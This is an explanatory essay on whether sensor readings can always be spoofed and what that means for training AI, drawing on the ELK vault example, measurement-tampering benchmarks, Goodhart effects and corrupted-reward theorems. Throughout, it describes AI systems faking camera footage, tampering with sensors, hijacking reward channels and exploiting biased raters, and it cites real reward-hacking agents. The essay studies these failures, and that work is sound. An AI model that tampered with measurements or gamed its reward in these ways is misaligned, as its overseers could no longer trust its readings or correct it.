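# Whether sensor readings can always be faked, and what follows for AI trained on them

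## The argument that no sensor reading guarantees a safe world

People who train an AI system mostly judge it from readings, such as camera images, logs, test results and scores from human raters. The system's own information about its surroundings also comes entirely from readings. *Spoofing* means producing a reading that would normally indicate some state of the world when that state doesn't hold. For example, a child who holds a thermometer against a lamp to get out of school has spoofed a fever. The worry with AI is that training rewards good readings, and a capable enough system might find that it can get the reward by faking them.

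Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the worry in its most general form in his June 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". The essay lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more, will kill everyone. In point 18, he argues that a reward given by people doesn't reliably show whether the AI did what they wanted, because an AI can also get a high reward by deceiving, corrupting or replacing them. Point 19 extends this to all sensory input. He writes that nobody knows a function of a webcam's picture that would guarantee the safety of the people outside the picture in "every world with that webcam showing the right things". He calls this "a fact about the territory, not the map", meaning that it concerns the environment and would hold for any AI.

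Yudkowsky makes two claims in point 19. The first is that nobody currently knows such a function, which a discovery could overturn. The second, stronger claim is that "lethal-to-us possibilities exist in some possible environments underlying every given sense input". If that is right, no such function exists.

### A vault, a diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building that protects a diamond from thieves. The building has too many actuators for its owners to operate well, so an AI operates them while the owners watch the room through a camera. To choose each sequence of actions, the AI uses a predictor that takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence, and outputs what the camera will show if the AI carries out that sequence. People rate samples of predicted footage, and a model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then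 searches many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage the model rates highly.

This loop uses only footage and ratings of footage, with no direct check on the diamond. That hardly matters for simple action sequences, because the owners can follow what the AI is doing. But they can't follow complicated ones, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake may be rated exactly as highly as a plan that stops the thief.

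The link between the diamond and the owners' verdict can break in the scene, in the sensor, or in the person.

A *staged scene* changes what is in front of a sensor without tampering with the sensor itself. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report, a robber takes the diamond and replaces it with a fake between two frames of video, while every camera works perfectly. The same post describes a small grid world with two cameras that detect colour and a pressure plate that measures weight. With diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something as heavy as the diamond on the plate, all three sensors give accurate readings of the wrong objects.

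*Sensor tampering* is interference with a sensor or with the channel that carries its reading. For example, someone could play old footage into the camera's cable, so that the video no longer depends on light from the pedestal.

The remaining weak point is whoever looks at the picture. A guard can be asleep, bribed, or replaced by a script that types "all fine" every hour. Even honest raters make regular and predictable errors, as point 20 in MIRI's edition of the essay notes. An early example of a trained system exploiting such errors is a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. A reading can also arrive intact but mean nothing to the person who receives it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser range-finder data to a human operator, who has all the points but can't tell from them what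 shape anything is.

These should be kept separate because they need different defences. For example, sealing a cable doesn't help if the diamond is a glass fake, nor does adding a second camera if a guard has been bribed.

Yudkowsky's claim also covers cases in which nobody fakes anything, because an accurate reading can leave out the fact that matters. The diamond may be on its pedestal, the camera working, and the guard honest, while the staff have been poisoned in a corridor that has no camera. Or the harm may not have happened yet, as in one of his scenarios, where an AI strikes before people know there is a fight. The thesis that every reading can be faked is therefore slightly narrower than the one in point 19, which is that every reading is compatible with disaster.

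### The observation function

Let S be the set of possible states of the environment, which is everything outside the AI, including the cameras, the cables and the guard. Let W be the set of possible readings. The *observation function* O assigns to each state s in S the reading O(s) that it produces. Because the cameras are part of the environment, tampering with one changes s and leaves O the same. O already assigns a reading to each state in which a camera has been tampered with.

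For any reading w, the states s with O(s) = w are its *look-alikes*: someone who has only w to go on can't tell them apart. Call a state dangerous if people come to serious harm in it, whatever the readings show. The claim is then:

> For every reading w in W there is a dangerous state s in S with O(s) = w.

The claim concerns the territory in the sense that it describes the world without mentioning an AI. It depends on which states are possible, which of them are dangerous, and how the sensors respond.

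Suppose that the owners choose a set of acceptable readings and let the system run as long as the current reading is in the set. This rule guarantees safety only if no acceptable reading has a dangerous look-alike. If the claim is true, the only rule that meets this condition is one that accepts no readings. A single reading with no dangerous look-alike would refute the claim, and the owners could then guarantee safety by accepting only that reading.

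The vault needs only four states and two readings to show this. Let the loss of the diamond stand in for serious harm.

| State | What is in the vault | Reading | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | The diamond on its pedestal, camera working | "diamond" | No |
| s2 | An empty pedestal, camera working | "empty" | Yes |
| s3 | A glass copy on the pedestal, camera working | "diamond" | Yes |
| s4 | An empty pedestal, old footage playing | "diamond" | Yes |

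States s1, s3 and s4 all produce the reading "diamond", and only s2 produces "empty". Each reading can come from a dangerous state, so the claim holds in this small example. In practice, it is enough if every reading an overseer would *accept* can come from a dangerous state, and no owner would accept "empty". An owner who insists on seeing a diamond rules out s2, the plain burglary, but not s3 or s4.

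Suppose the owners replace the camera with a better instrument, O\*, which reads "home" in s1 and "gone" in the other three states. Only s1 produces the reading "home", and s1 is safe, so the claim is false for O\*.

The new instrument works because of which states it groups together, not because it records more detail, since both instruments have only two readings. A camera with a billion distinguishable pictures would still give s1 and s3 the same reading if the copy were good enough. In general, the claim fails for any sensor that records every fact relevant to safety, meaning that two states with the same reading are always both safe or both dangerous (provided that at least one state is safe). Logic alone therefore can't establish Yudkowsky's claim, which also depends on the empirical premise that no buildable device has an observation function like O\*.

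There is some reason to believe him. A real device could behave like O\* only if it responded to the diamond's actual location and S contained no state in which someone had altered the device, its cable or its reader to produce "home" anyway. The Alignment Research Center adds an extreme case in which the robber leaves an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond. No measurement of the pedestal could then reveal the swap, so the instrument would need a record of how the object got there.

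A cheaper approach is to install more sensors. The look-alikes of a combined reading are the states that produce every one of the separate readings at once, so adding a sensor can shrink the set but never enlarge it. For example, a scale under the pedestal would rule out any glass copy of the wrong weight. The question is whether the set always still contains a dangerous state.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a small simulation in which a vault that still holds its diamond and one that doesn't can produce the same measurements. The vault is a list in a short Python program, and it starts out containing a Diamond object. Code for a "protector" and a "robber" runs, and then the program measures the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".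 In one example, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, the robber takes the glass, and the diamond is still there. In another, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, then overwrites the shine function so that it always returns the right number and the description so that it always lists a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond. Both programs produce the same three measurements. The second combines two kinds of spoofing: the hardness reading is accurate but comes from the rock, while the shine and description readings come from tampered instruments.

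Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. They write that any success would be "at best an empirical contingency", and the approach may stop working against a system that executes more sophisticated plans. They also dislike that it leads to owners continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

### From the claim to a prediction about trained AI

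The existence of dangerous look-alikes doesn't mean that any AI will bring one about. Point 19 needs roughly four premises to get from its remark about webcams to its conclusion that a sufficiently powerful AI optimising for good readings kills people. The numbering of the premises is not Yudkowsky's.

1. Many states of the environment share a reading.
2. For every reading that an overseer would accept, some of the states that share it are dangerous.
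3. Training signals depend on the environment only through readings.
4. Strong optimisation for good readings reaches the dangerous states.

The first claim, that every sensor reading fits more than one state of the world, is hard to deny. Counting partly supports it, since if there are more states than readings, at least two states must share a reading, but counting doesn't show which reading they share. For every reading to fit more than one state, something in the environment must be able to vary while the reading stays fixed. With an ordinary camera, nearly everything behind it can change without affecting the image.

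Premise 2 depends on what "possible" means. Possible states might be all those that one can describe without contradiction, those that the laws of physics permit, or only those that somebody could actually bring about from the present situation with the means at hand. In the widest sense, the premise is easy to grant and not very alarming, because it applies equally to every fuel gauge and smoke alarm that people sensibly trust. It is alarming in the narrowest sense, but then each case needs evidence that the actuators in that particular building could be used to produce a convincing fake. Yudkowsky writes only of "some possible environments", so a reader can easily grant the premise in the wide sense and then find it used in the narrow one. Premise 4 needs the narrow sense, because no AI can reach a state that is merely conceivable.

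Premise 3 is close to true by definition. Friedl and colleagues make it part of their formal account of training. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs in which arrows between variables show what affects what, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and for the objective that its developers train it on. In their main example an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all of these, but no one measures it, so no arrow can run from sunshine to the training objective. In the notation above, if O(s) = O(s'), then any reward computed from the reading is the same in s as in s'. (O here has to cover everything the developers have to go on.)

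It does not follow that the *trained system* will be indifferent between s and s'. For example, the data that Roger and colleagues call trusted consists of 5,000 small vault programs, built from 29 templates that were chosen so that the measurements are never all positive when the diamond is gone. A model could fit this data perfectly by tracking the diamond or by tracking whether all three measurements are positive. The training signal doesn't distinguish between the two, and which one the model learns depends on things like its architecture and the training algorithm. Yudkowsky accepts that a system's goal might come to point at something in the environment by accident, and says this partly happened in humans. But he denies that anyone knows how to make it happen on purpose.

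That leaves premise 4, which matters most to the argument and has the least support so far. For it to be true, the AI must be able to produce a dangerous look-alike, its search must find a way to do so, and something must favour that state over the honest one. If s1 and s3 give the same picture, they earn the same reward, so some other difference must favour stealing the diamond. Perhaps the fake takes less effort to produce. Or it may be more dependable, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that takes permanent control of its reward button, after which no honest failure can reduce its reward. The two versions of the vault show that look-alikes can exist, but not how often an optimiser would end up in one. Christiano and colleagues offer a thought experiment, and Roger and colleagues wrote their discrepancies by hand instead of training an AI to find them.

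This matters because Yudkowsky asks for much less than a guarantee. In the preamble that MIRI reprints, he says that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that none of his points is about what is impossible in principle. Yet a claim about "every world with that webcam showing the right things" is a claim about guarantees. A rule about readings could fail to guarantee safety and still be right 999 times in a thousand, which is far better than he demands. Premises 1 and 2 don't establish whether a rule would be that reliable. His conclusion also requires that optimisation make the rare dangerous world with the right readings a likely one.

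### Whose readings?

So far, "the reading" has meant whatever the people in charge rely on. But the vault has two observers, and the argument means something different for each.

The overseer judges the AI from readings, which it gets through an observation function O_H. If every reading that O_H can produce could also come from a dangerous world, the overseer can't certify from readings alone that the world is safe. The AI also learns about its surroundings from readings, through its own observation function O_A. If the same is true of O_A, the AI itself may be wrong about the world. From the AI's point of view, the overseer is part of the environment, and the reward the overseer gives is another reading.

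Sometimes an AI can tell that a reading is false when people can't, and sometimes the reverse is true. An AI that plays old footage into the camera cable has a record of doing so, so it can tell s4 from s1 when the owners can't. In the weather example of Friedl and colleagues, the wind gauge jams and reports "no wind" from then on. An AI that has only that station's reports and doesn't know about the fault will be wrong about the wind, but developers who check its answers against another station can catch the error.

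Observers can even learn different things from identical readings. The drone and its operator both receive the range-finder data, but the drone may have a far better idea of what is in front of it. Friedl and colleagues therefore define "observable" and "latent" (not directly observed) relative to a particular agent at a particular decision, and apply the definition to the developers as well as the AI. They point out that the original vault report never specifies whose latent facts it is about, although all its problem cases involve facts that are latent for the humans.

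Yudkowsky's webcam also hides the difference, because the same picture is both the AI's input and the basis for its designers' score. The remedy depends on who lacks the information. If only the overseer doesn't know what happened, it might help to get the AI to report what it has worked out, which is the problem known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). If the AI doesn't know either, an honest report won't help. *Is ELK enough?*, a post that came out of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, explores such cases. The diamond has a definite location, and the plan contains all the information needed to work it out, but some reasonable predictor designs would answer "Yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" wherever the diamond was.

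## Why an optimiser makes unlikely fakes likely

The claim that every reading could come from a dangerous world closely resembles an old argument about human knowledge. René Descartes wanted to doubt everything he could, so he imagined an all-powerful demon deceiving him. His experiences would be the same whether the demon or a real world of rocks and trees caused them. Philosophers now mostly use a version in which a supercomputer stimulates a brain in a vat exactly as nerves stimulate a brain in a body.

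The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* sets out the argument as follows. To know that it is sunny, a person must know that they aren't just dreaming it. But they don't know that, because people can dream anything they can experience when awake. So they don't know that it is sunny. Experience corresponds to the vault's sensor reading, and the dream, the demon and the vat are look-alikes of the ordinary world.

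Hardly anyone changes their behaviour because of this sceptical argument. If Yudkowsky's point 19 were only scepticism applied to webcams, engineers could ignore it. Philosophers' replies to the sceptic help show what his point adds to scepticism.

### What evidence leaves open

Philosophers of science call it *underdetermination* when the evidence isn't enough to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle it, but in other cases no observation would help. The same entry explains that Newton's theory predicts exactly the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at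 a constant velocity.

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis predicts an observation only when combined with other beliefs, including beliefs about how the measuring instruments work. For example, a picture of a diamond is evidence of the diamond's presence only if the camera works and nobody has staged the scene.

How much this matters depends on how strong the claim is. *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, an encyclopedia article, separates the claim that evidence can't prove a theory from the claim that it can't even make the theory probable. Evidence almost never proves a theory that goes beyond it. No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, though a large number may make it likely. Larry Laudan complained in 1990 that people who draw dramatic conclusions from underdetermination show only that a rival theory is logically possible, then write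 as if it were as reasonable as the accepted theory.

The same complaint can be made of Yudkowsky's remark about webcams. The remark is about which possibilities a reading can't rule out, but his conclusion depends on how often the lethal ones occur.

### Which replies to the sceptic help an engineer

One common reply to the sceptic is that the ordinary world is the best explanation of our experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, most philosophers agree that people often infer the best explanation, but they dispute the exact form of this reasoning and whether it is justified. *The abductivist reply to skepticism* finds fatal objections to most versions of the reply and defends only those that appeal to principles people can know without experience. In *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, Carter agrees with the philosopher Ernest Sosa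 that the reply has no prospect of success.

Engineers still rely on agreement between sensors, and usually they are right to. If three cameras and a scale all indicate that the diamond is on its pedestal, the simplest explanation is that it is. But this reasoning assumes that the readings agree because they reflect the same real scene. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, explains that if someone tampers with the sensors to show a convincing fiction, the readings agree because the fiction was designed that way. The agreement then gives the owners no reason to believe the diamond is there rather than faked.

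A Bayesian reply is more useful. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, starts from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

> P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(E | H) measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence. Huemer argues that "I am a brain in a vat" predicts almost nothing, because the computer could give the brain any experience. To show what most of those experiences would be like, he had a program generate 200 images of 1,000 by 1,000 randomly coloured pixels, and they all looked like static. If every possible stream of experience were equally likely, a brain in a vat would almost certainly get the equivalent of static, but our experience isn't like that.

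The sceptic can answer that the scientists running the vat want the experience to make sense. Huemer replies that they might want many other things, such as giving the brain pleasure, making something funny or producing the sensation of purple. They would also need equipment that never visibly lags and a vast program with no visible bugs. Few possible scientists have both the aim and the skill. The sceptic can add both to the hypothesis so that it predicts ordinary experience, but this extra detail makes the hypothesis less probable to begin with. In *1% Skepticism*, Eric Schwitzgebel, who takes scepticism unusually seriously, gives all the radical sceptical scenarios together a probability of only about 1%.

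This should reassure the owner of an ordinary security camera, since very few of the things that could go wrong in a building would leave a perfect picture of a diamond. It is less reassuring when an AI runs the building and chooses its actions by how good the predicted footage looks. The AI then takes the place of Huemer's scientists. Huemer found their purpose improbable, but the AI has a similar one, because it searches for actions that produce exactly the picture the owners expect. A more capable AI is also more likely to have the skill required. Huemer's reasoning still applies, but with different probabilities.

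Hilary Putnam's reply to the sceptic is the least useful to an engineer. He argued in 1981 that people can refer to trees or vats only if they have had some causal contact with them, or with things they could use to describe them. A brain that has always been in a vat has had no such contact, so its word "vat" doesn't refer to vats, and its thought "I am a brain in a vat" isn't true. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument works, but even if it does, it doesn't cover a brain that someone moved into a vat last night, whose words would keep their normal meanings at least for a while.

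Owners watching a spoofed camera are in the same position as someone whose brain was moved into a vat last night. They have seen plenty of diamonds and know what the word means, but that doesn't tell them whether theirs is still in the vault. Some philosophers rule out a recent move into a vat by pointing to the current state of medical technology. To rule out a spoofed camera, engineers need the same kind of evidence about what is technically possible in their own building.

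### Consistent, probable and selected

A dangerous state is *consistent* with a reading if it could produce that reading. It is *probable* given the reading if the reading usually comes from a dangerous state. It is *selected* if a process looking for ways to get the reading would usually end up in a dangerous state.

A lamp could always have produced a thermometer reading of 39°C. If a nurse takes the temperatures of children picked at random, though, that reading probably means a fever. Now suppose the school excuses any child who reports 39°C on the morning of an exam. Some children will look for a way to get that reading, and heating the thermometer with a lamp is much easier than getting a fever.

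Only the consistency claim needs almost no support. The other two depend on how often things happen, and Bayes' theorem applies to both, but with different starting probabilities. The chance that the vault holds a glass copy depends on things like the number of skilled burglars in the area when there is no search, and on how common plans that produce a glass copy are among the plans searched when there is one.

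Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that the AI in charge of the vault tries plans at random and carries out the first one whose predicted footage looks good. A fraction h of all plans really protect the diamond, a smaller or larger fraction f fake it, and the footage looks the same either way. Then:

> P(honest | looks good) = h / (h + f)

If 1 plan in 1,000 protects the diamond and 1 in 1,000,000 fakes the sensor readings, a billion plans include about a million that protect it and a thousand that fake the readings. A plan that looks good therefore has about a 99.9% chance of protecting the diamond.

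Now suppose the thieves become much more skilled, so that only one plan in a billion really protects the diamond, while faking the footage stays as easy as before. A billion plans now contain about one that works and a thousand fakes. The probability that a plan that looks good really works falls to 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

Fakes are equally rare in the easy and hard tasks, the camera is the same, and the AI has no preference for deception. It ends up with a fake on the hard task because doing the task has become harder than faking it, and because it keeps searching until a plan looks good. The search takes about a thousand plans on average for the easy task and about a million for the hard one. If it stopped after a thousand plans, it would nearly always return nothing on the hard task, and the owners would at least know that it had failed.

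This fills part of the gap in premise 4, the claim that strong optimisation for good readings reaches the dangerous states. A fake doesn't have to earn more reward than an honest plan if it is easier to find. ARC likewise says the danger arises if tampering with the sensors is easier than achieving the goal. It compares this to a test for prime numbers that is nearly always right but becomes unreliable when someone uses it to search for a number with a further property that primes rarely have.

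A good record on easy tasks would give the owners little warning. If each good-looking plan for an easy task had a 99.9% chance of being honest, they would have about a 60% chance of running 500 easy tasks without a fake, and they might then trust the system with a hard one. If they did catch a fake, they would probably improve the sensors. If only one plan in a trillion could fool the new sensors, a good-looking plan for the hard task would again have about a 99.9% chance of being honest. But the remaining fakes would be the ones that defeat every sensor, and a still harder task could make them likely again. ARC worries that people who keep improving their measurements could get systems that work well for a long time, then abruptly and catastrophically take power away from humanity.

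The calculation doesn't establish how large h and f are in practice. An owner could try to estimate f by listing ways to fool the cameras, but the list would leave out fakes that nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about science, where a theory that fits the facts may have a thousand rivals that no one can conceive. The problem is worse if the system is more capable than its owners, because a powerful AI searches parts of the space of options that people don't, as Yudkowsky notes in MIRI's edition of his essay.

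A fake also doesn't have to be lethal. Taping a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens loses the diamond but kills nobody. For Yudkowsky's conclusion to follow, the search must favour fakes that harm people over fakes that don't. This could happen if people would notice the photograph and take it down, because a plan that also stopped them would keep the good readings for longer. But that is a further claim about which plans do best, and the ratio of h to f isn't enough to establish it.

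### Goodhart's law and the best of n plans

The effect is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual form, the law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, exam results may be a fair guide to how much pupils know until a school starts teaching only what is in the exam.

So far, the search has taken the first plan that looks good enough. Suppose instead that it generates n plans, scores each one and takes the plan with the highest score. Let each score be the sum of the plan's true quality and an error. The chosen plan will tend to have both high quality and an error in its favour, so its score will usually exaggerate its quality.

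With ordinary errors of this kind, the winning plan is worse than it looks, but searching more plans still finds better ones. If quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, about half of the winner's lead over an average plan is real and the rest is error. Going from a thousand plans to a million raises the winner's true quality from about 2.3 to about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, though the exaggeration grows too.

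Fakes are a different matter, because a plan that achieves nothing can get full marks. Go back to the easy task, where honest plans outnumber fakes by a thousand to one, and suppose that staged footage always looks slightly better than real footage, perhaps because a real room has dust and shadows. A single fake among the n plans then beats every honest plan. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

| Number of plans compared | Chance of at least one honest plan | Chance that the winner is a fake |
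|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The earlier figure of 99.9% is based on the assumption that honest plans and fakes look equally good. If the search picks at random among plans that tie for the top score, comparing more plans doesn't change that figure. But if fakes look even slightly better, a large enough search will almost certainly pick one, even when the task has plenty of honest solutions.

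More search can also help. If the overseers can find some small flaw in every fake, an honest plan wins as soon as the search comes across one. For the hard task, finding one would take roughly a billion plans, including about a thousand fakes that the overseers would have to mark down correctly. The effect of strong optimisation therefore depends on whether the very best scores go to honest plans or to fakes.

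### The driverless car

One objection comes from driverless cars, which learn from sensor data what pedestrians, dogs and other cars look like, and then recognise real ones well enough to drive among them. If learning from readings can connect a system to real pedestrians, it might also connect one to a diamond, or to human safety. Yudkowsky himself accepts that the problems on his list don't show up in the same way when people try to stop today's robotic cars from running anyone over.

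The car's recognition system works in a mostly passive world. It typically learns from recorded images that people have already labelled, and its outputs can't change the labels or the street. Pedestrians don't disguise themselves as lampposts to fool it. A mannequin in a shop doorway may occasionally fool it, but how often depends on how many mannequins there are. Dangerous look-alikes are rare, and because nothing is searching for them, engineers can measure the error rate on some streets and expect roughly the same rate on similar ones.

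Suppose the designers now use the recognition system to compute a reward. A second program, the planner, decides how to drive, and it scores better when the system registers fewer pedestrians as close to the car. The planner can raise its score by keeping its distance from people, but also by approaching them from an angle at which the system misses them, or with the sun shining into the camera. If recognition fails in 1 of every 10,000 situations, a planner that compares 100,000 ways of driving will come across about ten in which it fails. Engineers can no longer use the measured error rate to predict how often the car will miss someone, because the planner chooses situations by their readings, and a missed pedestrian produces a good reading.

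Even this car might be safe. Leaving room for pedestrians is easy, so honest ways of driving would vastly outnumber those that exploit a blind spot. Unless exploiting a blind spot scored better, the planner would nearly always choose an honest way of driving. The objection therefore holds for easy tasks, as long as fakes have no advantage among the highest-scoring plans.

The argument also holds when the search is weak. ARC expects it to be much easier to build sensors that randomly generated actions can't defeat than sensors that a powerful AI can't defeat. But a more capable system won't propose random actions, and any system that proposes coherent plans is more likely both to do the task and to tamper successfully. ARC also describes a simple plan that is hard to exclude, in which the system builds another agent and leaves the tampering to it. This puts a lower limit on the chance of accidental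 tampering, however good the sensors are, although overseers could watch for signs of such delegation.

Finally, the objection holds when faking is hard enough. Faking the readings of many different sensors may take more work than doing the task. ARC says that in the modern world it would be "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion that succeeded and left no trace. But ARC is uneasy about relying on this, because the most capable AI systems might then be trying to tamper with their sensors, and only a favourable balance of physical power would stop them.

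People will give more capable systems harder tasks and let them search more widely, and those systems will be better at producing convincing fakes. They will also be better at finding honest solutions, so a task for which weaker systems could find almost none may become easy. Whether greater capability favours fakes or honest solutions will probably vary by task. The record of driverless cars is weak evidence about this for tasks that no person knows how to do, because careful driving was achievable from the start.

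## Proofs that readings alone can leave the truth undetermined

The vault example shows how a search can end in a fake, but its result depends on invented numbers. Some researchers have instead tried to prove what a learner can't work out from its readings, however well it learns.

### A model of corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. In their model, the agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state s has a *true reward* R(s) between 0 and 1, which measures how much the designers value it. What the agent receives, however, is the *observed reward*:

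> R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

Here C_s is the *corruption function* for that state. It returns the true reward unchanged in an honest state, and it can return a different number in a corrupt state.

One example is a household robot that steps into the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, and gets the maximum reward for as long as it stands there. In the shower, C_s turns every number into 1. Another example is a real agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game. It circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets, and lost every race, yet it scored about 20% more than a winning strategy. The game was working properly, but the score didn't measure what the designers wanted. The model covers both cases, as well as software bugs and agents that hijack their own reward channel.

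Unlike in the vault, the agent in the model always knows exactly which state it is in, and only the reward can be false. Such an agent in the vault would know that the diamond on the pedestal was glass, but it wouldn't know whether the owners minded. Everitt and colleagues list hidden states as an open question, along with corruption that the agent's own actions can change.

The proofs measure failure by *regret*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on everything the agent has observed so far. Its regret in an environment is the best policy's expected total true reward in that environment minus its own. Its worst-case regret over a class of environments is its highest regret in any of them.

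### The mirror proof

Theorem 11 in the paper is a "No Free Lunch" theorem. It assumes that nothing is known about the true rewards or the corruption, so every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under that assumption, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest that a policy can have.

To see why, suppose an agent has ten steps and can spend each one in room A or room B.

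| Environment | True reward in A | True reward in B | Observed reward in A | Observed reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mirror | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the mirror environment, room B is the good one, but the corruption function turns every 0 into 1 and every 1 into 0, so the agent observes the same thing in both environments. Since its policy depends only on what it observes, it spends the same number of steps, x, in room A in both (or the same number on average, if it chooses at random). It earns x in the honest environment and 10 − x in the mirror.

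An agent that knew which environment it was in could earn 10 in either. The policy's regret is therefore 10 − x in the honest environment and x in the mirror. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. The worst possible regret is 10, which an agent incurs if it always stays in room A and is in the mirror environment. A policy that tosses a coin at every step has an expected regret of exactly 5 in both environments, and no agent, however intelligent, can guarantee a lower regret across both.

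The general proof works in the same way. To make the mirror of any environment, replace each true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s), and replace each corruption function C_s(r) with C_s(1 − r). The two changes cancel out:

> C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s))

The observed rewards are therefore the same in both environments, so any policy behaves identically in both, and over t steps its true total rewards in the two add up to t. Take the environment with the biggest gap between the highest total that any policy can earn, M, and the lowest, m. That gap, M − m, is the largest possible regret. A policy that earns G there has a regret of M − G. In the mirror environment it earns t − G, while the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least half of M − m.

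The theorem covers whole histories, so in one respect it is stronger than the claim that a single reading has dangerous look-alikes. The agent can visit every room as often as it likes and still learn nothing about which environment is real. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues call the result "not surprising", because without any limit on corruption, observed and true reward are effectively unconnected. Their shower robot might suspect that its reward in the shower is false, but if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the false one.

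Engineers usually know more than Theorem 11 assumes, such as that water can short-circuit a sensor and flour doesn't. Once they can rule out even a few kinds of corruption, the theorem no longer applies, and the question becomes how much they need to rule out.

### Two false scores among many

Everitt and colleagues then make much stronger assumptions. The designers have certified some states as safe from corruption, and at most q of the remaining n "risky" states are corrupt. The environment is also easy, in that the agent can reach any state from any other and stay in any of them, and good states are common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2.

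They consider two learners that know all this. Both start with a probability for every possible environment and apply Bayes' theorem as they observe more. One maximises expected observed reward, while the other maximises expected *true* reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. The second aim does not necessarily solve the problem, even though a learner that wants true reward has no reason to step into the shower just for the reading.

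According to Theorem 16, it isn't enough. If at least two states can be corrupt, some classes of environments meet all these conditions, yet both learners' worst-case regret, averaged over time steps, approaches 1 − 1/n, which is close to the maximum of 1 when n is large.

Suppose there are ten risky rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the learner whose goal is true reward thinks that high observed rewards usually go with high true rewards, it will visit all ten and then settle in the room with an observed reward of 1. Now suppose that in another environment eight of the observed rewards are accurate, but the room that shows 1 has a true reward of 0.1, and the room that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The learner sees the same ten observed rewards, so it settles in the same room and gets 0.1 per step when it could have got 1, a regret of 0.9. With a hundred rooms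 and still only two inaccurate observed rewards, the regret would be 0.99.

The proof also covers a learner whose unusual beliefs lead it to prefer a room with a middling score. Whichever room the learner chooses, the class contains an environment in which that room is nearly worthless and the lowest-scoring room is the best.

The learner can be misled even if it reasons well from its evidence, and even if it allowed for a swap from the start and correctly judged one unlikely. It observes each room's reward only while it is in that room, so nothing ever contradicts a false score. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, agents can avoid this problem if they can observe a state's reward from other states.

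### Why the worst case may not be the usual one

Theorem 16 concerns the worst environment in the class, which the proof constructs according to the learner's preference. A typical environment could be much better for the learner. Suppose two of the ten rooms, chosen at random, had swapped scores. Only 9 of the 45 possible pairs include the room that scores 1, so that score would be accurate four times out of five. A learner that settled in that room would earn 0.9 per step on average, compared with 0.1 in the worst case. The theorems don't assign probabilities to environments, so they can't show which figure is closer to what happens in practice.

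The worst case is still worth taking seriously. In the shower and the boat race, the agent prefers exactly the states that are corrupt, which Everitt and colleagues point out would be very unlikely if corruption were random. Like the driverless car's planner, the agent ends up where errors are in its favour, so a single score that is too high can be enough to mislead it.

They demonstrate this on a small grid of 25 squares. In one version, four squares have a true reward of 0.9, one corrupt square has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and empty squares are worth 0.1. An agent that landed on squares at random would be on the corrupt one 4% of the time. But after a million steps, agents using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.009, because they had spent almost all their time on the corrupt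 square. The experiment shows what ordinary learning does when the highest observed reward in an environment is false. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers put the corrupt square there and chose its reward.

### Judges who see only the log

The people who give rewards can also corrupt them by making predictable errors, which Yudkowsky discusses in point 20 of his essay (MIRI's edition). Random errors would matter less, because they tend to cancel out over many ratings. But if raters consistently favour answers that sound confident, for example, a model trained to predict their ratings will be more accurate if it learns that bias too. The model that best predicts human ratings therefore does not accurately describe what people want. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised the ratings would kill the people who gave them.

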